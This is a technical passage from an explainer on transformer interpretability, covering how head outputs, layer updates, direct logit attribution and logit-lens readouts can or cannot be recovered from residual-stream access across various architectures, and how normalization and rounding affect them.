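a_l − bias = W_O r

If W_O is invertible, the equation has one solution. The user can solve it for r, cut r into twelve pieces of 64 numbers, and multiply each piece by its block of W_O to get the head outputs.

Knowing W_O rules out adding a vector v to one head's output and subtracting it from another's. Each head can write only within the 64-dimensional space spanned by its own block of W_O, so v would have to lie in both heads' spaces. When W_O is invertible, these spaces share only the zero vector.

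The method needs the residual stream at the layer's midpoint, between attention and the MLP, because inverting W_O can't separate the attention output a_l from the MLP output m_l. It also recovers r but not which tokens r came from. Even when W_O is invertible, the result can be numerically unreliable, because if W_O shrinks some direction by a factor of 1,000, solving for r enlarges any error in that direction by the same factor.

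When the heads have more dimensions in total than the stream, the attention output doesn't uniquely determine what each head produced. For example, suppose the stream is two numbers wide and two heads each produce a single number. Head 1 writes r_1 × (1, 0) and head 2 writes r_2 × (1, 1). If the attention output is (3, 1), then r_2 must be 1 and r_1 must be 2. If a third head also writes r_3 × (0, 1), the values (r_1, r_2, r_3) = (2, 1, 0) still fit, but so do (3, 0, 1) and infinitely many others.

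Many current models are in this position. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 128 heads for the larger model in the family, each 512 numbers wide, and a stream width of 7,168. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the same stream width. Its model card lists 96 heads, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives each head's width as 128. The smaller models in the table below are from the KV-cache experiments.

| Model | Heads × head width | Stream width d | Can W_O separate the heads? |
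|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 64 = 768 | 768 | Yes, if invertible |
| SmolLM2-135M | 9 × 64 = 576 | 576 | Yes, if invertible |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 × 256 = 2,048 | 2,560 | Yes, if its columns are independent |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 × 128 = 2,048 | 1,024 | No, 1,024 dimensions stay free |
| Kimi K3 | 96 × 128 = 12,288 | 7,168 | No, at least 5,120 stay free |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128 × 512 = 65,536 | 7,168 | No, at least 58,368 stay free |

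Gemma 3 adds a complication, because it normalizes the attention output before adding it to the stream, and that removes the original scale.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro discards information in two stages. It first divides its heads into 16 groups of eight and compresses each group's 4,096 numbers to 1,024. It then combines the groups into one vector of 7,168 numbers. Even someone who had the compressed groups couldn't separate the eight heads in each one.

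When there are too few equations to determine the head outputs, a standard least-squares solver will still return an answer, typically the one with the smallest norm. These head outputs add up exactly to a_l, so checking the sum won't show whether they are correct.

### Layers with no midpoint

Some models, including EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia, run attention and the MLP in parallel. Both sublayers read x_l, and the layer adds both results to the stream at the end. The update is still a_l + m_l, but the stream never contains one without the other. An interface has to expose a_l or m_l directly for the user to separate them.

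The parallel design makes neuron activations easier to recover for someone with the weights. The MLP doesn't depend on the attention output in the same layer, so they can compute all of a position's neuron activations from x_l at that position alone.

### Models with several residual streams

DeepSeek-V4 doesn't have a single residual stream. It uses a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, which keeps four streams side by side. Each is as wide as an ordinary one, so the state at each position is a 4 × 7,168 matrix in the larger model. Written X_l before a sublayer, it changes as follows:

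X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

A has four numbers and blends the four streams into a single input for F, the sublayer, such as attention or a mixture of experts. C also has four numbers, which set how much of F's output each stream receives. B is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the old streams with one another. The model computes A, B and C separately for each token, partly from X_l.

Simple subtraction now gives the wrong answer:

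X_(l+1) − X_l = (B − I) X_l + C F(A X_l)

Here I is the identity matrix. The first term on the right is old content that has moved between streams, so anyone who treated the whole difference as the sublayer's output would attribute earlier layers' contributions to the sublayer.

The constraints in mHC do leave a way to recover part of the output. DeepSeek requires B to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing moves content around without changing the total of the four streams. If s_l is that total, then

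s_(l+1) − s_l = (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4) × sublayer output

The four numbers in C are all positive, so without the model's weights the user can learn the direction of the sublayer's output but not its length. The result is approximate because the model enforces the constraint on B with 20 rounds of an iterative procedure that ends by correcting the rows, which can leave the column sums slightly off. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes B as approximately doubly stochastic, meaning that its rows and columns each sum to about 1. The user also has to read the streams between attention and the mixture of experts, because across a whole layer the total changes by a weighted sum of the two outputs, with unknown coefficients.

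The trick fails for the original hyper-connections, whose mixing matrix has no such constraint. *mHC* (2025), which introduced the constrained version, reports that the unconstrained one impairs the residual connection's ability to carry a signal through unchanged and makes training unstable.

Exact recomputation is still possible for a user who has the weights and all four streams, since they can compute A, B and C from X_l. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model and tested how well one stream could replace another. They set two of the four streams to zero, restored one of them and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. The average repair ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the pair. A hook that returned one stream would therefore miss information the model uses, at least in this small model.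 The researchers also point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly.

The design has already spread beyond DeepSeek. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with four mHC streams.

### Models that reweight earlier layers

Kimi K3 changes the residual stream in a different way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, introduced a method that replaces the plain sum of earlier outputs with a weighted average. Before each sublayer, the model assigns new softmax weights to everything that earlier sublayers produced. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, writes the input to sublayer t as

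h_t = Σ_i α(t, i) o_i

where o_0 is the token embedding, o_i is the output of sublayer i, and the weights α(t, i) sum to one. They depend on a learned query for sublayer t and on the outputs themselves, so they vary from token to token.

Suppose the model gives the embedding and the first output a weight of 0.5 each. Before the next sublayer, it gives them 0.2 each and gives the new output o_2 a weight of 0.6. The difference between the two inputs is

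−0.3 o_0 − 0.3 o_1 + 0.6 o_2

Only the last term comes from the new sublayer. The first two come from the change in weights, and the user can't remove them without the weights or the separate outputs.

The reweighting can be substantial. In a 24-layer model that Su trained, the final average could draw on 49 sources, but its weights were as concentrated as equal weights on about 19 sources.

To save memory, Kimi K3 uses a block version of the method. Su reports that it groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and averages over at most nine sources, counting the embedding. Within a block, the outputs add up to a running sum. With a hook on that sum, a user could again recover a sublayer's output by subtracting the sum's value before the sublayer from its value after. The sum restarts from zero at each new block, so subtracting across a block boundary does not give a sublayer's output. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*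 (2026) describes a model with much shorter blocks of four layers each, so the user would have to find the boundaries for each model.

In the full version without blocks, the model has to keep every earlier output because later sublayers may give it a new weight. An interface that gave access to these stored outputs would provide every attention and MLP output without subtraction, but it would not separate the attention outputs by head.

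The code for a particular checkpoint shows whether subtraction works, but the model family's name is not a reliable guide. Raschka's notes on Kimi K3 describe attention residuals as already part of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model. But Raschka's *attention residuals* explains that the released Kimi Linear checkpoint uses ordinary addition, and that Moonshot tested the new method in a separate experiment.

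### Small updates lost to rounding

Even when the layer identity is mathematically exact, stored numbers have limited precision. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, the values it can represent are 0.5 apart, such as 100, 100.5 and 101.

Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 100 and the attention sublayer adds 0.2. The sum rounds back to 100, so subtraction gives an update of zero. If the sublayer adds 0.3, the sum rounds to 100.5 and the update appears to be 0.5. Averaging over many tokens doesn't necessarily help, because a sublayer that always adds 0.2 to a coordinate between 64 and 128 will always appear to add nothing.

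Rounding error tends to be a bigger problem in later layers. Chen and colleagues observe that in ordinary models the stream grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to about 0.4%. If an update is 1% as large as the coordinate it changes, the error can reach 39% of the update. Errors this large also make solving for the heads with W_O riskier.

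Whether the difference is wrong depends on where the rounding happened. If the model itself keeps the stream in bfloat16, later layers also receive 100, so the subtraction correctly gives the change that reached them. A hook on the attention output would instead show the 0.2 that was rounded away when it was added to the stream. If the model keeps the stream in a more precise format and the tool rounds it only when saving, later layers did receive the 0.2, and it is missing only from the saved copy.

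Converting saved bfloat16 values to a more precise format before subtracting avoids adding new errors, but it can't recover digits already lost. To keep those digits, the user has to save the stream in a more precise format or run the whole model in one. In float32, which takes twice the memory, neighbouring values between 64 and 128 are less than 0.00001 apart. However, running the whole model at higher precision makes its activations differ slightly from those of the bfloat16 version that people use.

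## How much of direct logit attribution survives?

Direct logit attribution splits the difference between two tokens' logits into the amounts that individual components add. With a residual-only interface, a user can still compute these amounts exactly for whole layers. To split a layer's total among its heads and its MLP, they need either hooks inside the layer or the weights and saved streams to recompute their outputs.

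### The formula

Suppose A and B are two candidates for the next token, with unembedding vectors u_A and u_B. Researchers usually explain the difference between their logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out the reason, which is that this difference equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Softmax normalization subtracts the same amount from every logit to give the log-probabilities, so that amount cancels. If A's logit is 3 higher than B's, A is about 20 times as likely as B.

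GPT-2 small's final LayerNorm acts on x_12, the last residual stream. Call its learned weights γ and its learned offsets β. Multiplying γ into the unembedding vectors, coordinate by coordinate, gives a single direction:

w = γ ⊙ (u_A − u_B)

The logit difference is then

logit(A) − logit(B) = w · (x_12 − mean) / scale + β · (u_A − u_B)

The vector x_12 is the sum of the components' outputs, and centring a sum gives the same result as centring each part and adding the parts up. If c stands for one component's output, this becomes

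**logit(A) − logit(B) = Σ_c w · (c − mean of c) / scale + constant**

Each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. Every term uses the same scale, which the model computed from x_12 during the run. With that scale held fixed, the formula is exact for that run.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) states the same identity for models with RMSNorm, which needs no centring. Gao and Gao compared the sum of the terms with the model's log-probability difference on every prompt. The average error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 nats in SmolLM3-3B. The models ran in bfloat16, so rounding could account for this error.

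Many papers use a shorter formula. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) takes the dot product of a head's output with one token's unembedding vector. This ranks the heads at a position correctly if the unembedding matrix already includes the centring and γ, because all heads at that position share one scale.

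A head's term can also be split by source token. The head output is a weighted sum of values, so token j's share is the attention weight A(i, j) times the dot product of w with the centred W_O v(j), divided by the scale. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these shares to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token. Splitting by token requires attention patterns and values as well as head outputs.

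### What the user needs besides activations

A residual-only interface returns x_12, from which the user can compute the scale. The user also needs γ and the two unembedding vectors, which together contain only 2,304 numbers in GPT-2 small. For an open-weight model, the user can read these from the downloaded weights without running the model. The offset β affects only the constant.

A provider that keeps them private could instead offer an endpoint that takes a vector, applies the final normalization and the unembedding, and returns logits. This works less directly than it seems, because LayerNorm divides each submitted vector by that vector's own scale. An update and a copy of it ten times as long would return almost the same logits. The user can undo this in three steps:

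1. Submit a vector of zeros, which returns the constant.
2. Submit the update and subtract the constant from its logit difference.
3. Multiply the result by the update's own scale and divide by the scale of x_12.

Even without such an endpoint, a user can solve for w and the constant from x_12 and the log-probabilities of A and B at enough positions, just as they could solve for the unembedding from full logits. The provider would have to return both log-probabilities at all those positions, even where both tokens are very unlikely.

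### From components to layer totals

Replacing c with the layer update x_(l+1) − x_l gives layer l's direct contribution to a logit difference. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct logit attribution for a layer this way.

Suppose a layer has two heads and an MLP, and the final scale is 10. The dot products of w with the three centred outputs are 60, −40 and 10, so the heads contribute +6 and −4 and the MLP contributes +1. The layer update is the sum of the three outputs, so its dot product with w is 30, and a residual-only user finds that the layer contributed +3.

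| Hook points available | Terms in GPT-2 small, besides biases | What the example layer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer boundaries | 13 | +3 |
| Boundaries and midpoints | 25 | Attention +2, MLP +1 |
| Head outputs and MLP outputs | 157 | +6, −4, +1 |
| Head outputs and neuron activations | 37,009 | +6, −4, and neuron terms that add up to +1 |

The +3 is correct, and it may be all that someone needs to find the depth at which the model settles on an answer. It is less useful for finding important components. A layer with a single head that adds +4 would rank above this one, even though this one contains a larger contributor. And if the heads' contributions changed on another prompt but the total was still +3, the user wouldn't see the change.

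Gao and Gao's results for Qwen3-4B show components opposing one another. They gave the model twelve example sentences with made-up labels and had it label a new one. The right label scored 0.68 nats higher than the other label. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66 to this difference, attention in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. When they changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, the difference changed by −1.33. The contribution from attention in layers 30–35 changed by −1.12, while that from the late MLPs changed by +0.25. If those MLPs are all in layers 30–35, the layer totals would show only a change of −0.87 for that band, hiding the MLPs' opposing change.

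Cancellation is much heavier among smaller components. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counted each neuron and each coordinate of each head's averaged values as a component. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token typically summed to seven times the net contribution in its favour. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 of the 46,080 components were enough to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 were needed to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

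Oskin argues that the smaller number is the meaningful one because most of the opposing contributions come from keeping the residual stream organized, not from a rival answer. Either way, a user with full component access has to choose how to count contributions. In layer totals, much of the cancellation has already happened.

### The logit lens

Instead of decoding what each layer added, a user can decode everything the stream contains so far. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate stream:

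lens(x_l) = W_U · norm(x_l)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. For GPT-2 small, a residual-only interface supports this at all 13 boundaries.

If the user divides by the scale of x_12 at every layer, the lens's logit difference at x_l is the running total of the attributions up to that point. In the example, this total might be +2 before the layer and +5 after it. The usual lens divides by the scale of x_l instead, so the change between two readouts doesn't exactly equal the layer's attribution.

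Reading the stream at a layer's midpoint, between attention and the MLP, gives readouts that residual-only users miss. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, reads the stream both before attention and before the MLP. Comparing these readings shows whether the correct answer weakens during a layer's attention or during its MLP.

The lens assumes that a layer represents a token in the same direction as the final layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that this often fails in early layers, that the lens's readouts are biased towards some tokens, and that the lens doesn't work at all on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Access to heads and neurons wouldn't solve this, because decoding their outputs with the final unembedding relies on the same assumption.

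Two alternatives also run on the residual stream alone once someone has fitted them. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by training it to reproduce the model's final output. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) notes that this biases the lens towards that output, which is a drawback when looking for intermediate results. The Jacobian lens multiplies x_l by a matrix that estimates how small changes at layer l would alter the final stream, averaged over many texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of Claude models, computed these matrices from 1,000 prompts. Computing them requires gradients through the model, so a user with only residual-stream access would need someone with fuller access to supply the matrices.

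The Anthropic study found that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, only the Jacobian lens gave readable results, but the researchers still considered the logit lens quite useful. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on Minerva-7B, looking for correct answers that the model had suppressed. The Jacobian lens found four that the logit lens missed, and missed none that the logit lens found. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). In all four, the right token ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens, so a cutoff looser than the top ten would have narrowed the gap.

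A failed readout doesn't show that information is missing. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf built a steering vector from worked examples and checked whether adding it made the model perform the task. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering worked even though the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. A small neural network trained to read the residual stream found the answer in five of those ten.

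But these gaps are hard to interpret. Nadaf applied the lens to activations from unsteered runs, where the model may not yet have computed the answer. Nadaf also counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, but counted the lens as successful only if the answer appeared in its output at one token position.

A successful readout also does not show that later layers use the information the lens finds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore calls such a readout representational rather than causal evidence, and pairs its lens measurements with interventions on the same streams.

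### A head whose output disappears

Direct logit attribution can mislead even when the user has access to every component. If a later head adds the negative of what an early head wrote, attribution assigns the two heads opposite contributions, although none of the early head's output remains in the final stream.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head to which this happens. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model that the researcher Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Its stream is 512 numbers wide, and each layer has eight heads. To track a component's output b through the stream, they used the projection ratio:

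PR(x, b) = (x · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 if all of b is present in x, 0 if none of it is, and negative if x points against b. The researchers computed it for every component on 300 random samples from the training data.

The ratio for head 2 of layer 0 rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the stream, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to that head's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it, and the middle half of the samples ranged from about 70% to 113%.

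The researchers tested whether the layer-2 heads were responding to the early head, head 2, by subtracting its output from the stream those heads used to compute their values. The early head's output then stayed in the stream after layer 2's attention, with a ratio of 0.91 instead of 0.12. So most of the removal depended on the layer-2 heads reading that output.

The researchers then computed how much the early head and the layer-2 heads each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens on 30 samples. For the layer-2 heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on reading the early head. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the layer-2 heads cancelled about 61% of the logit difference that attribution assigned to the early head.

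Janiak and colleagues used this to build four prompts on which attribution is misleading. They found four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with the early head's output and, for each one, wrote a prompt that makes it the most likely next token. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ends with "either on the top or on the", and the model predicts "bottom" ahead of "top". Attribution gives the early head substantial credit for this prediction. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, its attribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of the heads that ranked highest on each prompt.

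This shows that the early head wasn't using the words about the cupboard to choose "bottom", but it doesn't directly measure how the prediction would change without the head, because the researchers recorded the head's attribution rather than the model's output. The individual terms still add up correctly, but it would be a mistake to read the early head's term alone as its effect on the prediction.

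### Could a residual-only user have noticed?

Layer totals don't remove the problem. The early head's contribution is part of layer 0's total, and the cancellation is part of layer 2's. A user could compare the two totals over many prompts and notice that they tend to have opposite signs. But that pattern could also have other causes, and it wouldn't identify a head.

Janiak and colleagues detected the removal because they had the head's own output to use as b. A residual-only user could try the whole of layer 0's update instead. Suppose the rest of that update is three times as long as the head's output and at right angles to it. If layer 2 removes 90.7% of the head's output and nothing else, the projection ratio becomes

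(0.093 × 1² + 3²) / (1² + 3²) ≈ 0.91

Removing nearly all of one head's output would look like a 9% loss of the layer's update. A user with the weights and the residual streams entering layer 0 could recompute the head's output and run the original test on later boundary streams.

The researchers recommend testing an attribution on varied prompts, especially prompts with different correct answers, because spurious contributions may average out. A residual-only user can do this for layer totals. The researchers also recommend combining attribution with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from another run and measures the effect on the model. A residual-only user, however, can replace only the combined output of all earlier components at a layer boundary.

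Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and say more research is needed to find out how common the pattern is. Newer work suggests that the broader problem extends beyond that head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists later attention heads and later MLPs among the sources of error in scores that follow only the direct path. A later head can amplify or cancel an earlier one's contribution, so the direct score may even have the wrong sign. An MLP can turn a vector that promotes no particular token into one that raises the answer's logit.

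### Attribution compared with removal

Attribution also credits the last component to write an answer rather than the components that computed it. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao traced the labels to a large group of "reader" heads in the upper layers, which copy the matching label from the examples. These heads accounted for about a quarter of the direct change when the correct label switched. But on a related set of prompts, transferring the outputs of just 20 readers from one prompt to another produced 60% of the full change. Only about a third of this effect reached the logits directly, and late attention heads and MLPs passed on the rest.

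Removing components leads to a different mismatch, because the outputs of the remaining components change in response. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions to a prediction, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their attributions.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses attribution to measure this self-repair in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It removes heads that copy the answer from earlier in the text and compares the other components' attributions before and after, using the original run's normalization scale both times. It treats copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, separately from other heads and MLPs. A residual-only user could repeat the comparison for layer totals but couldn't tell whether a change came from a copy-suppression head becoming less active or another head in the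 same layer becoming more active.

Direct logit attribution can differ even from a component's direct effect on the logits. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 small's residual stream after the last layer, so that later components couldn't respond, and recomputed the logits. Over 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each, the attributions differed from the measured effects by 49% of the effects' average size. The discrepancy arose because subtracting a head's output also changes the final LayerNorm's scale, and it disappeared in a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. They measured only the correct token's logit. Most attribution studies use the difference between two logits, which cancels any error the two tokens share, so the discrepancy could be smaller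 there.

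## Why does it matter whether values are taken before or after normalization?

Normalization removes a vector's length, so a user who has only normalized values can't tell how large the residual stream was or how much a layer added to it. Layer updates and logit attributions both depend on these magnitudes.

With the learned gain γ and offset β included, the two common formulas are:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean) / scale + β, where scale = √( (1/d) Σ (x_k − mean)² )

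RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / scale, where scale = √( (1/d) Σ x_k² )

RMSNorm discards one number per position, the vector's scale, and LayerNorm also discards the mean. Before the gain is applied, every normalized vector has a length of about √d, which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small.

In a model with RMSNorm and a gain of 1, a two-dimensional residual stream x_l = (3, 4) has a scale of √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, so the normalized vector is about (0.85, 1.13). If the layer adds (3, 4), the stream becomes (6, 8) and the scale also doubles, to about 7.07, so the normalized vector stays the same. Subtracting one normalized state from the other therefore gives zero, even though the layer added a vector as large as the original stream.

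With most updates the result is wrong in a way that's harder to notice. If the layer adds (3, 0) instead, the stream becomes (6, 4), which normalizes to about (1.18, 0.78). The difference between the normalized states is (0.33, −0.35). The layer seems to have reduced the second coordinate, which it never touched. In general:

difference = update / new scale + x_l × (1/new scale − 1/old scale)

The second term is old content that shrank because the scale grew. An attribution based on normalized states would include that shrinkage in the layer's contribution.

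Losing the mean through normalization matters less. LayerNorm maps both (3, 4) and (8, 9) to (−1, 1), so a layer that adds 5 to every coordinate appears to do nothing when values are taken after normalization. But in GPT-2, the added 5s don't affect any logit, because every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm that removes them.

Residual-stream vectors vary widely in length in real models. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that attention in layer 3 raises the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, nearly ten times the length for other tokens. Normalization rescales the vector at every position to a length of 32 before the gain is applied.

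### Putting the scale back

Saving one extra number per position repairs the loss under RMSNorm, and saving two repairs it under LayerNorm. If y is the normalized vector, then under LayerNorm

x = mean + scale × (y − β) / γ

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm needs only scale × y / γ. In the doubling example, the saved scales 3.54 and 7.07 turn two identical vectors back into (3, 4) and (6, 8). The user has to know γ and β, and any coordinate with a gain of zero is lost for good. A very small gain magnifies rounding errors.

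The user also has to know whether the tool has "folded" the normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that the centring, the gain (γ) and the offset can all move into neighbouring layers' weights, which leaves only the division by the scale. Folding doesn't change the model's logits, but it changes the vector that a hook after normalization returns. Dividing that vector by γ to undo the gain is a mistake, because the gain hasn't been applied to it.

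The scale can be hard to obtain. The TransformerLens guide to TransformerBridge lists `hook_scale` as an old name for the normalization's output, which would explain why the hook's documented width is 768 instead of 1. If the software follows the guide, a script that divides a head's output by this "scale" will divide each coordinate by a different number without raising an error. It's safer to compute the scale from the vector at `ln1.hook_in`, before normalization.

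A user with the model's weights can sometimes work out scales that nobody saved. In a pre-norm model, attention reads only the normalized copy of the stream, so normalized inputs at every position are enough to compute the attention output a_l. Leaving aside the mean, and with γ and β removed, the two normalized states then satisfy

midpoint scale × normalized midpoint − old scale × normalized x_l = a_l

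In GPT-2 small this gives 768 equations for two unknown scales. They have a single solution unless a_l points along the stream. If it does, as in the doubling example, the equations determine only the difference between the scales.

### Is the last hidden state normalized?

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a list of hidden states, one for the embeddings and one for each layer. Most users treat these as x_0, x_1 and so on, but the last entry may be an exception. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the last entry doesn't always match the model's `last_hidden_state` output, because some models normalize or otherwise process that output before returning it. The page doesn't list those models.

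In *Last layer hidden state*, a user on Hugging Face's forum asked whether the last of GPT-2's 13 vectors is taken before or after the final LayerNorm. Version 4 of the library stored it after the final normalization for both GPT-2 and Llama, so GPT-2 users got x_0 to x_11 directly from the residual stream, followed by a normalized x_12. vLLM's extraction feature saves the last layer's vector before normalization, so the two programs can return different final vectors for the same model and text. Modular's MAX software for running models avoids the ambiguity by offering two named settings, `all` and `all_normalized`.

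Suppose the stream entering the last layer is (3, 4), the layer adds (3, 4), and the library returns the normalized result, (0.85, 1.13). Subtracting the incoming stream gives an update of about (−2.15, −2.87), so the layer seems to have erased most of the stream when it actually doubled it, and its attribution has the wrong sign. The earlier layers' attributions are also wrong, because their contributions should be divided by the scale of the last stream, which is 7.07. The scale computed from the normalized vector is 1, which makes those contributions about seven times too large.

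Logit lens code has a related problem if it applies the final normalization to every entry in the list, because it then normalizes the last entry twice. The second normalization changes almost nothing if the gain γ is 1, but with any other gain the code applies γ twice, and the lens no longer reproduces the model's own logits at the last layer.

That failure can also be used to test which kind of vector the library returned. A user can multiply the last entry by the unembedding matrix, with and without applying the final normalization first, and see which result matches the model's logits. To get the raw x_12, a user can put a hook on the output of the last layer instead of reading the list.

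### Layers that normalize what they add

Some models also normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the outputs. With RMSNorm, the midpoint becomes

midpoint = x_l + γ ⊙ a_l / scale(a_l)

and the share that one head adds is

γ ⊙ head output / scale(a_l)

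The scale here is computed from the sum of all the heads' outputs. Suppose that on one prompt, one head produces (3, 0) and another produces (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), with a scale of 3.54, so with a gain of 1 the first head adds (0.85, 0) to the stream. If the second head produces nothing on another prompt, the same output from the first head adds (1.41, 0). The first head's raw output is identical on both prompts, although its contribution to the stream is 40% smaller on the first prompt.

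A user of component-level hooks therefore has to rescale raw head outputs before attributing logits to them. Rescaling requires the scale, the combined attention output before normalization, or the outputs of every head in the layer, so a file with only the heads of interest isn't enough. Neurons have the same requirement, because their contributions share a scale computed from the whole MLP output.

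Residual-stream users don't have this problem. Subtracting x_l from the midpoint gives what attention added after normalization and gain, and subtracting x_l from the layer's output gives the correct update for the whole layer. They can't recover the raw output's length, but later layers never receive it.

### What freezing the scale leaves out

Direct logit attribution holds the final normalization scale fixed. Removing a component would also change that scale, so the component's term only approximates the effect of removing it.

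The stream (6, 8) from the earlier example could be the sum of two component outputs, each (3, 4). If a token's logit is the first coordinate after RMSNorm, it is 6/7.07, or about 0.85. With the scale frozen at 7.07, each component gets credit for half of this, about 0.42. But removing either component and recomputing the scale leaves the logit unchanged, because (3, 4) normalizes to the same vector as (6, 8).

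The error can also go the other way. If a component adds (0, 4) to a stream of (3, 0), its attribution to this logit is zero because it writes nothing to the first coordinate. But it raises the scale from 2.12 to 3.54, which lowers the logit from 1.41 to 0.85.

The 49% discrepancy that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 small comes from comparing two quantities for each head output c, where r is the final stream and W_U the unembedding:

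attribution = W_U · LN(c), using the scale of r

direct effect = W_U · LN(r) − W_U · LN(r − c)

The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 66%. Fine-tuning alone didn't reduce the gap, which was 58% in a control model that kept its LayerNorms through the same number of training steps.

Computing the direct effect requires only the final stream, the component's output, the final normalization and the unembedding, with no need to rerun the model. A residual-only user can calculate it for whole layers by subtracting a layer update from x_12 and normalizing what remains. However, direct effects don't add up to the logit. In the example with two equal components, both effects are zero, although the logit is 0.85. Frozen-scale attribution is better for dividing up a logit, while the direct effect is better for finding what the final stream would have produced without a component.

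The same issue arises at every normalization inside the model. Baroni and colleagues note that each component affects almost every later one through the normalization scale, whatever direction it writes in. Researchers who map the connections between components often hold these scales constant too.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the logits almost entirely by changing their scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP layer with unusually large output weights that hardly favour any token over another. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

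In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely to a small set of directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The researchers found the set by splitting the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The strength drops close to zero around the 755th. Writing to the remaining dozen or so makes the residual-stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number. The logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident without changing its top choice much.

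To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases freezing the scale removed most of the effect. (The paper calls the frozen-scale result the "direct effect", whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term for a quantity that includes the change in scale.)

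Neuron 2378 in layer 11 is especially active when text repeats itself. The researchers took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model gives high probability to a wrong token.

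The researchers found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. Direct logit attribution would rank these neurons as unimportant, even for a user who can read every neuron activation. A residual-only user can check for the effect across layer 11 as a whole by subtracting the layer's update from x_12 and computing the output probabilities with the old scale and again with the new one. A large difference in entropy shows that the layer is changing the model's confidence through the scale, but finding the neuron responsible requires neuron-level access. With only normalized states, the user can't tell whether the layer added to the ignored directions or removed something from the others.

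### Models without normalization

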